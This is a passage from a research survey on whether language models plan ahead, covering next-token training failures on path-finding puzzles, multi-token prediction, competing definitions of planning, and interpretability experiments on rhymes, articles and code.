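Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same thing could happen with stories. If a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, the author may have decided on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model trained with teacher forcing is given both before it predicts the resolution, so it may learn to produce resolutions without learning to prepare for them.

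### How much the failure shows

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small changes to the puzzle make it learnable with teacher forcing. Using fresh puzzles throughout training wasn't enough by itself. Small transformers did learn some versions when Frydenlund also did one of the following:

- hid or replaced some of the earlier answer tokens during training;
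- trained on puzzles with branching paths, then tested on the original kind;
- asked for a path through a random node on the correct path, which was sometimes close to the start;
- mixed puzzles of different lengths.

According to Frydenlund, these changes all let the model learn the task in smaller pieces. If the given node is only one step from the start, the model can learn a single backward step and later extend it. In the original puzzle, the goal is always the same distance away, so there are no easier cases to learn first. Mixing lengths works even though it leaves the Clever Hans cheat available, so blocking the cheat is unnecessary.

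Frydenlund also argues that the difficulty lies in learning to follow several links inside the network without writing down the intermediate steps, rather than in planning. In one experiment, models first had to match the beginning of every path with its end. They could identify the right beginning and then had only to follow the links from there, with no choice to make. They still solved the task in just 4 of 80 runs.

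These results show that next-token training can teach this kind of task, but not that it does so reliably. None of the changes kept working as the puzzles grew. When Frydenlund returned to the original fixed set of puzzles, asking for a random node on the path worked in only 3 of 20 runs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the original failure on puzzles of several sizes. Ordinary text is probably more like Frydenlund's mixed puzzles, since it contains both easy and hard cases of most skills, but nobody has shown that this mix is enough for stories.

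The failure is also compatible with the soft-value equation. Blondel and colleagues reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan that reaching the lowest next-token loss requires the correct first step, so the problem must be in reaching that minimum, not in the objective. Bachmann and Nagarajan also accept that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts. The claim that next-token prediction "can't plan" could mean that no weights would produce the right token, which is false here, or that training often fails to find such weights, which is sometimes true.

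### Predicting several tokens at once

If the later tokens are too easy to copy, one remedy is to ask for them earlier. In multi-token prediction, the network has several output heads, each of which turns the same hidden state into a probability distribution. One predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. With k heads, the loss at each position is the average of k penalties:

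loss at t = −(1/k) × [log p₁(xₜ₊₁) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ)]

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several tokens ahead but used only the next-token head to generate text. On puzzles with two paths of five nodes, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million training examples.

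They then used puzzles that branch at every step, so a model can't find the next node by copying a single link. Next-token training began to work on these puzzles and improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited, so blocking the cheat can't be its only advantage.

Huang and colleagues also tested two tasks without graphs. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

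| Task | Next token only | Two tokens | Seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |

The gain was enormous on 3-SAT but small on Countdown, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

They analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest possible puzzle to find out why the extra token helps. In one example, the prompt lists the links "3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6", then the goal 0 and the start 3. The model has to write 6 and then 0. The second token is easy to predict from the prompt because it is the goal, which always comes immediately before the start. Learning to predict it trains the first layer to look one place back.

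Looking one place back also helps inside the list of links. At the 0 in "6 0", it finds the 6. The second layer then only has to match the goal with its other appearance in the list and read off the number stored there. That number is one step back from the goal, and it is the correct next token.

With next-token training alone, the second layer initially averages over every position. The right answer is somewhere in the list but never immediately before the start, so the gradient pushes the first layer away from attending to the previous position. Huang and colleagues proved that the simplified network could solve the puzzle with the right weights, but that its early training moves in the wrong direction. The proof covers only this simplified network and one extra token, though they found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger puzzles.

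Researchers have tried several other ways to make training look further ahead:

- *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) studies whether predicting several nodes helps a model combine known routes, for example by inferring from a route from A to B and another from B to C that C is reachable from A.
- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tests a method that predicts hidden states as well as tokens. On the original path-finding puzzle, the results suggest that this helps a model find general solutions from limited data, though the paper calls them inconclusive. Some rival methods that had done well with an endless supply of fresh puzzles did worse with a fixed set of 200,000.
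- Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, object that ordinary next-token training makes a model commit to one token at every step and spend the same amount of computing on each. They propose a training method called latent lookahead to address both problems.

Huang and colleagues note that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 have adopted multi-token prediction. The phrase "trained only to predict the next token" therefore does not accurately describe even the pretraining of those models.

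Developers also use it to generate text faster. A part of the system that needs little computation drafts several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one forward pass. Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026), in *SEED*, trained the last few layers of a model to write such drafts and made generation up to 2.7 times as fast on average for models with about 4 billion weights. The additional training also increased the information about future tokens in the hidden states. A probe that finds a later word in a model like this may be detecting the result of explicit training to predict future tokens.

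## What would count as planning

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about a later word. Whether that amounts to planning depends on the definition, and researchers use several that differ greatly in how much they require. Five cases help to separate them:

- a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and goes on adding two;
- a language model that already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", and then writes "is Austin";
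- a model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming;
- a poet who picks a rhyme and then writes a line that ends on it;
- a chess program that tries out moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best result.

### Finding a later word

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, use the loosest definition of planning. They train a small probe on a model's hidden states from before the first word of its reply to predict something about the whole reply, such as its length or which animal will appear in a story. They leave out anything the reply's first token would settle. If the probe does clearly better than chance, they conclude that the model planned its response.

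The counting program passes this test. When its memory holds a 4, a probe can predict that the program will print 10 three steps later, although the program contains only a number and an instruction to add two. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this example to argue that decoding a later token is not enough. A probe might also make the prediction itself. If a story opens beside a pond, the probe could predict "frog" from the setting, whether or not the model has selected an animal.

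Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe predicted the animal about as well as in the original study. They then replaced the hidden states at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those states determined the choice, the other animal should have appeared, but this happened less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. Usually the animal didn't change. The models could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so they may have stored a choice at an earlier position, but the states that the probe read clearly had little effect on the choice.

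In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) use the more cautious term "planning-compatible representation" for what a probe finds when it can decode the later word much better at one position than at others.

### Causing the word and leading up to it

A stricter definition requires the representation to affect what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans forward when its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word. Ma and Rui similarly use the term "causally active planning site" when copying in a hidden state from a run with a different rhyme switches the text to that rhyme. At the line break, most of the models they tested met only their weaker standard.

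The "Austin" case meets the requirement for forward planning because removing the representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" could stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was, so that word doesn't prepare for "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen therefore also require backward planning, in which the same representation causes the model to write words that make the later word fit. In "an accountant", the representation of "accountant" does this by causing the model to write "an" instead of "a".

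An intervention can show planning only if researchers also know what the altered state represents. If someone changes the 4 in the counting program's memory to a 5, the program prints 7, 9 and 11 instead of 6, 8 and 10, so the intervention changes both a later output and the outputs leading up to it. The program still doesn't meet the definition, because its memory holds no representation of 10 until it gets there, and it doesn't print 6 and 8 to prepare for 10.

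Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn these ideas into a formal test for sparse features. A feature encodes a later token if that token is among those whose probability the feature most directly raises. Researchers then subtract the feature at an early position and let the model continue. The feature counts as planning if this

1. changes the next token,
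2. changes at least one token between that one and the later token, and
3. removes the later token from the output.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears. They use "can't say" for unclear cases, such as when the later token is already in the prompt or the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

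Read literally, this test excludes "an accountant", because no token comes between "an" and "accountant". Nainani and colleagues say their definitions aren't exhaustive, and the exclusion seems to be a gap in the wording rather than a reason to reject the case. A better objection is that a model might store "an accountant" as a single phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply with sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the number determines the verb. A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a phrase.

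Changing the earlier words also isn't the same as making them lead somewhere. An intervention might produce a different line that suits the new rhyme no better than the old line did. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, therefore call planning "successful" only if the words in between make the later word more likely. To test this, they take a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove the last word and hide the line it had to rhyme with. If the model still fills in "trick" or another word with the same rhyme more often than chance, the line itself leads up to that rhyme. (Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" for any earlier representation of the later word, and require it to have a causal effect only when the planning is successful.)

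### Comparing alternatives

A poet may consider both "night" and "light" before choosing one, and some evidence suggests that language models can also represent several candidates. Nainani and colleagues report that in the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". This is more than the two conditions require, but both words could be active because they rhyme, without the model comparing them. The alternatives also have to concern something later in the text, because every forward pass would qualify if candidates for the next token counted.

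*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. It distinguishes search from having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions. A network can represent such a sequence and act on it without having compared it with any other.

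*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition close to search, under which a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

Both groups studied the same kind of network, which was trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban and isn't a language model. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the level impossible. Both groups found plans in the network that a probe could read, and both could change the network's moves by editing those plans. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

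The two teams reached different conclusions about how the network arrived at its plans. Bush and colleagues saw it build routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replace a promising route that turned out to be blocked. They concluded that it plans by something like a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw it revise its plans, but they found no sign that it held several at once or gave each a value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. Part of this disagreement is about whether dropping a bad route counts as evaluating it. The rest is empirical, since the network might store values in a form the probes missed.

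*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced this kind of network, proposed using the network's behaviour to judge whether it plans. The network solved puzzles that seem to need planning, coped with new levels after training on few examples, and solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. This standard is easy to apply to any system. But as Bush and colleagues point out, a network could behave this way by following complex rules of thumb, so they looked inside this one.

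*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses "latent planning" to mean discovering a strategy of several steps and carrying it out within one forward pass. This is more demanding than either of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. A model might choose the words of a whole line to fit a rhyme and still be unable to do this.

### Classical planning

The branch of computer science called automated planning starts from a formally stated problem. As Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Planning*, set it out, the problem consists of

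- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function T, which gives the state that results from each action;
- an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states.

A solution is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that leads from the initial state to a goal state, where each new state is

sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ)

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a plan as executable if the rules allow each action in the state where it occurs, and as valid if it also ends in a goal state.

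For a rhyming couplet, the state could be the text so far, and each action could add a token. The goal states would be the texts whose second line makes sense and rhymes. Any model that writes such a couplet has produced a valid plan, even if it improvised every word. The counting program also produces a valid plan if the goal is to print 10. Classical planning defines what makes a plan correct, but not how a system must find one, so a program that looks up stored solutions would meet its definition.

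This makes it a good standard for behaviour. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues object that the usual success rates can hide illegal steps, so they checked every action against formal rules that the models couldn't see. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model had to give the whole plan in advance. On impossible tasks, the models recognised that no plan existed in fewer than 10% of attempts. A thorough search would have revealed this, so the failures are evidence that these models weren't searching thoroughly. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is now several generations old, and newer ones may do much better.

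### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "plan" to mean a state of mind. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) describes people as "planning creatures" who settle in advance on what to do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans. On this theory, an intention commits a person to act, which even a very strong desire does not do. People tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, and reason from them about what to do next.

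*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argues that a major purpose of having a plan is to reduce further thinking. It contrasts this with the usual approach in AI, which was to search through possible actions for a sequence that achieves a goal. Searching takes time, and the world can change meanwhile. Someone who plans to attend a meeting, for example, works out how to get there, ignores options that would make them miss it, and assumes in other decisions that they will be there. The plan can leave details open, such as which route to take. It should also be stable, though not so stable that the person ignores an emergency.

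The poet fits this account well. After settling on "night", the poet looks for words that lead to it and passes over those that don't, but may drop the rhyme if nothing works. A chess program that searches afresh before every move doesn't fit, because it abandons its earlier line of play as soon as another one scores higher. A system can therefore search without committing itself, or commit without searching, as when a person picks arbitrarily between two equally good options.

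Commitment is hard to define for a language model. A representation of "night" formed at the end of a poem's first line would persist while the model writes the second. But stability in Bratman's sense involves resisting reconsideration, which means little unless the system can reconsider. One test would be to make a better rhyme available halfway through the second line, then see when the model keeps the old one and when it switches.

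Philosophers also disagree about Bratman's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a dispute over whether rationality requires people to keep their intentions consistent, and some critics call such requirements a myth. It also notes that someone can wave an arm intentionally without planning to. Commitment may be central to how people organise a week but have little to do with how they produce a sentence.

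### The definitions applied to the five cases

The table assumes every case works as described. "Possibly" means the description leaves the answer open. For the poet, the decoding would have to use brain activity.

| Definition | 0, 2, 4, 6 | "Austin" | "an accountant" | Poet | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later output can be decoded | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Its representation causes it | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
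| It also shapes what comes before | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Several alternatives are in view | no | no | possibly | possibly | yes |
| Alternatives are searched and compared | no | no | no | possibly | yes |
| A commitment guides later reasoning | no | no | no | yes | no |

Classical planning isn't in the table because its verdict depends on which goal someone specifies, and not on how the system works.

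### Where to set the bar

Few people would call the counting program a planner, so decoding alone is too weak a test of planning. The serious disagreement is between the causal definition, which requires both forward and backward planning, and the definition that requires search.

One reason to reserve the word "planning" for search is that AI researchers have long used it that way. Search also explains how a system can respond when its usual route is blocked or its goal changes, because the system can compare the outcomes of different actions. A model that represents "accountant" early enough to write "an" may not have this important ability. Hanna and Ameisen themselves describe planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Their two conditions require much less, so a critic could accept all their results and still deny that the model plans.

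Maar and colleagues cite a related argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues that a system spending constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Some problems need far more search than others, and a single forward pass can't do more computation for the harder ones. This is a good argument against expecting one pass to solve arbitrarily hard puzzles. It doesn't show that a pass can't choose a rhyme, which takes little computation, and it applies less clearly to a model that generates thousands of tokens and can use each one in later passes.

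The main problem with requiring search is that much of ordinary human speech would then not count as planned. Maar and colleagues point out that people plan ahead when they speak, even though their general planning ability is limited. Someone who says "I need an umbrella" must normally have the noun ready before saying "an", but probably hasn't compared several possible sentences. If psychologists can call this planning in a speaker, it is hard to justify a higher standard for a language model that does the same thing. A defender of the search definition could reply that psychologists also use the word loosely, and that both cases should be called "preparation".

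Researchers can test the causal definition on a particular word in a particular model. It distinguishes a poet who starts from the rhyme from one who finds it at the end of the line, even though the finished poem may not show the difference. It also excludes "Austin", where the later word has no influence on what comes before it. Its weakness is that it treats choosing between "a" and "an" the same as carefully building a line of verse, so anyone who claims that a model "plans" in this sense needs to say how far ahead.

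The causal definition works better for claims about rhymes and articles, because the dispute there is about whether later words influence earlier ones. Evidence of search matters much more for claims that a model can work through an unfamiliar problem. If a model meets the causal definition for a rhyme, suppressing the rhyme should change the line, but the model may not have compared that line with any other.

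## Experiments on planning inside the network

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can select a rhyme before it starts a line, and that changing the rhyme at that point changes the rest of the line. Other groups have since looked for the same behavior in openly available models, with mixed results. All of these experiments are about the computation inside forward passes, and the researchers use the text a model writes only as evidence about that computation.

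### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise the rhyme. They thought that features for the right sound and the right topic would combine at the end of the second line to make "rabbit" the most likely word. When they traced "rabbit" back through the network, they found that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. These features later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

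The team then tested this result by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. In the traced network, the "rabbit" features had activated features linked to producing phrases such as "like a", which would explain why the comparison disappeared. This is evidence of both forward and backward planning.

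They also varied the position of the intervention, testing one token at a time. At each position, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" that they had found in another poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme. But both lines make sense and lead naturally to their last word, which is better evidence of backward planning than the success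 rate. One line the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

The 70% figure measures how well an inserted plan works, not how often the model plans without help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the other rhymes, or the researchers' dictionary of features may have lacked the right entries. The researchers also chose their detailed examples because the method worked on them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

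### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen started with a case that requires planning over a much shorter distance than a rhyme, which may be six or eight tokens away when the line begins. They tested whether five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, would produce "a" or "an" correctly after prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Every model produced "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14B model reached that rate for "an". The two smallest models always produced "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

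Failing to work out the next word doesn't fully explain these errors. In the task that asks how many dogs are left, some of the smaller models could calculate the answer but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for sparse features that were active at the end of the prompt and represented the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Both interventions had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is much more common and the models choose it by default. The noun's representation seems to matter mainly when the model has to go against that default.

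Much of the noun features' influence passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that because "accountant" often follows "an", its feature directly raises the score of "an". They changed the noun features while freezing all the others, which left only the direct effect. Zeroing the noun features then did less harm, and boosting them made the answers worse as often as better.

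The mid-sized models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. Far fewer noun features were active when the models failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", worked less well. The features found in that version responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender and so helps little in choosing the article.

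Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler method in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over questions whose answer was "an eye", did the same for "a heart", and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector near the end of a new question made the model answer "heart" more often and also shifted the article from "an" to "a". The article changed in the expected direction in all 23 models.

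The vector might have changed only the article, which then led the model to choose a matching noun. Maar and colleagues tested this with verbs in Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model, "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began its answer with "Now there". Steering at the question mark made the model continue with "is" in 93% of samples and give the answer "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number as well as the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced the new number 9% of the time.

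### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui looked for Haiku's line-break result in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, including one with 70 billion weights. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme word from hidden states, and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the advantage appeared at every size and grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model.

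On ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The rhyme word was also about eight tokens away on average, so the models evidently held information about it that they don't hold about most later words.

Activation patching then showed which models used this information. Ma and Rui ran a model on "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". One successful continuation was "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position:

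| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could decode the rhyme from the hidden states at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but replacing those states had almost no effect. A line break token that attends to "fright" will pick up its sound even if no later computation uses it. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break.

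In that model, replacing a single layer at the line break switched up to 63% of the rhymes. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%. The 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%. Information about the rhyme reached the line break around layer 30 of 62. Changing the last word's hidden state was very effective up to that point, but changing the line break's hidden state worked better afterward.

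Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which are the separate weighted sums within an attention layer. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of the rhymes switched, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state. Changing five randomly chosen heads had no effect, and changing one head at a time had no measurable effect.

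Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern. Steering at the last word could change the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. When they prevented later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to either the last word or the line break, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. The line break is therefore an additional source of the rhyme.

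Success at the last word is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because replacing the hidden states of "fright" with those of "fear" is much like editing the prompt. A model that chose its words without planning and used the earlier sound only to pick the final rhyme would respond in the same way. A rhyme stored at the line break is more suggestive, because the model has moved it to a new position before starting to write, but it could still be a copy of the sound that the model uses only at the end of the line.

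In very small models, the line break seems to have no role. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. When Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the line break and let a model write the whole next line, that word came first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. In another test, Jacopin replaced the complete hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

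Jacopin's interventions changed the rhyme only when applied at or next to the last token before it. Randomly chosen features also had most of their effect there, since that position feeds directly into the next-token distribution. An effect confined to one position is therefore not enough to indicate planning. This objection doesn't apply to Haiku, where the interventions that changed the rhyme were applied several tokens before it.

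Jacopin describes the results as limiting where the Haiku finding holds, not refuting it. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a finished rhyme, while Jacopin searched for features that directly raise the probability of rhyming words. Jacopin's search could miss a plan stored in another form. The test that replaced the complete hidden state avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on finding the right features.

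### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines to complete as couplets. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and at least matched the vowel about 80% of the time.

The researchers traced how the larger models rhymed the second line with the first. The models showed little sign of planning when they began the second line. Towards its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active and made the network attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14B model retrieved the "-ayed" sound partway through its next line and ended with "where the shadows laid".

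Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good for models that often fail to rhyme. The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether these words led up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each. The altered line was therefore no better a lead-in to the new rhyme, so this was forward planning with little sign of backward planning.

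Maar and colleagues got a more positive result. When they hid the first line and removed the last word of the second, all 23 models restored the rhyme more often than chance. When they steered a model towards a new rhyme, the lines it wrote led to that rhyme almost as reliably as unsteered lines led to their own rhymes. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

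Both studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The tests also differed. Hanna and Ameisen selected sound features with a rule that missed many of them, whereas an averaged steering vector includes everything that differs between two groups of lines. They also kept steering while the model chose the last word, which may have been enough to produce the new rhyme after almost any line. Maar and colleagues' test seems better for showing whether a line leads up to its rhyme, because they hid the first line and left only the words of the second to help the model predict the rhyme.

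However, a line can lead up to its rhyme even if the model prepared for the rhyme only near the end of the line. The phrase "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, but a model could choose that phrase after writing "Soaring above". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets they analysed. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout, but usually affected the next token significantly only towards the end of the second line. This agrees well with the late search for a rhyme that Hanna and Ameisen saw in Qwen3.

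Hanna and Ameisen also found some short-range backward planning in verse. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer the models partway through children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect depended heavily on steering strength, and few outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it.

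Most of this evidence concerns a rhyming sound rather than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a model end its line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the probability of the target word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models. The lines about green meadows and white rabbits are evidence that Haiku could plan for specific words.

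### Planning in code

Programs also contain early tokens that make sense only because of later ones. Nainani and colleagues applied their formal test for sparse features to Gemma 2 2B on short Python exercises. They used the first 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version solved. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 received neither label.

In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the mark. Its solution contained "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])", in which the 1 selects the second item of each pair. A feature for "1" was affecting the output eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write the comma after "marks". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. This left out the sorting rule, and the program failed its tests.

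In another exercise, the model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" was active just before the model wrote the opening bracket. Without that feature, the model instead wrote a recursive function that gave wrong answers.

These are good examples of a later token affecting a choice of structure, but "1" and "2" are common tokens in code, so a feature that raises the probability of "1" might also represent something broader, such as sorting by a chosen column. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that, for some of the features that passed their test, only one of the ten most promoted tokens was relevant. Suppressing a broad feature could change the program in the same way even if the model had not yet represented the "1".

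The base model solved all 11 of the exercises that the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 it had planned. The tuned model solved every exercise in both groups because the researchers had selected exercises it could solve. In the formula exercise, the base model represented both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of target but doesn't create the ability to plan. This is only a reasonable hypothesis, because the evidence comes from 13 planned exercises and one small model.

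### How far ahead models plan

The interventions cover fairly short distances. An article is usually one token before its noun, the "1" in the sorting program was eight tokens away, and the rhymes were typically six to eight tokens away. Researchers tested these particular distances, so models may plan further ahead. But none of these interventions shows a model preparing for the end of a paragraph or the conclusion of an argument.

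Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how the distance varies between tasks. They trained small models of their own and compressed large groups of hidden states into single codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the code for the whole prompt and the code for the hidden state that produces a later token:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

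The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, then p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b) and the result is zero. If there are two equally common codes and each always occurs with a different partner, the result is log 2, or one bit.

One set of models learned to write sentences in an artificial grammar, where the next token depends mostly on the nearby ones. The prompt's code contained the most information about the first new token, and about a fifth as much about the tenth token after that. Another set had to find a path through a network of nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On the shorter puzzles, which had two nodes to fill in, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node, which is next to the goal, than about the first, as one would expect if the models worked backwards. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made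 little consistent difference.

The same kind of model therefore appears to look much further ahead on one task than on another, which suggests that the distance depends on how much looking ahead helps with the task. However, mutual information measures only statistical association, and the researchers didn't intervene to test whether the models used the information.

Written reasoning seems to involve little foresight about the result. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of two models as they wrote out their reasoning for 12 kinds of problem. The models were Qwen3 32B and a 7B model that the researchers had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. One task was to say whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times. While the model counted, the probe's estimate of the answer stayed near 50%, the same as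 guessing, and it exceeded 90% only after the last digit. On simpler questions, the earliest hidden states gave some indication of the answer, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a rough guess from familiar patterns.

They conclude that the models have a "myopic" horizon. This is convincing for the final answer, but the evidence is weaker for the method. Someone who decides to count the digits one by one has a plan before knowing whether the total will be odd or even. The models were also close to chance at this task when they had to answer without writing anything down, so a probe could hardly have found the answer in advance. A model could represent the steps it will take in fair detail without representing their result.

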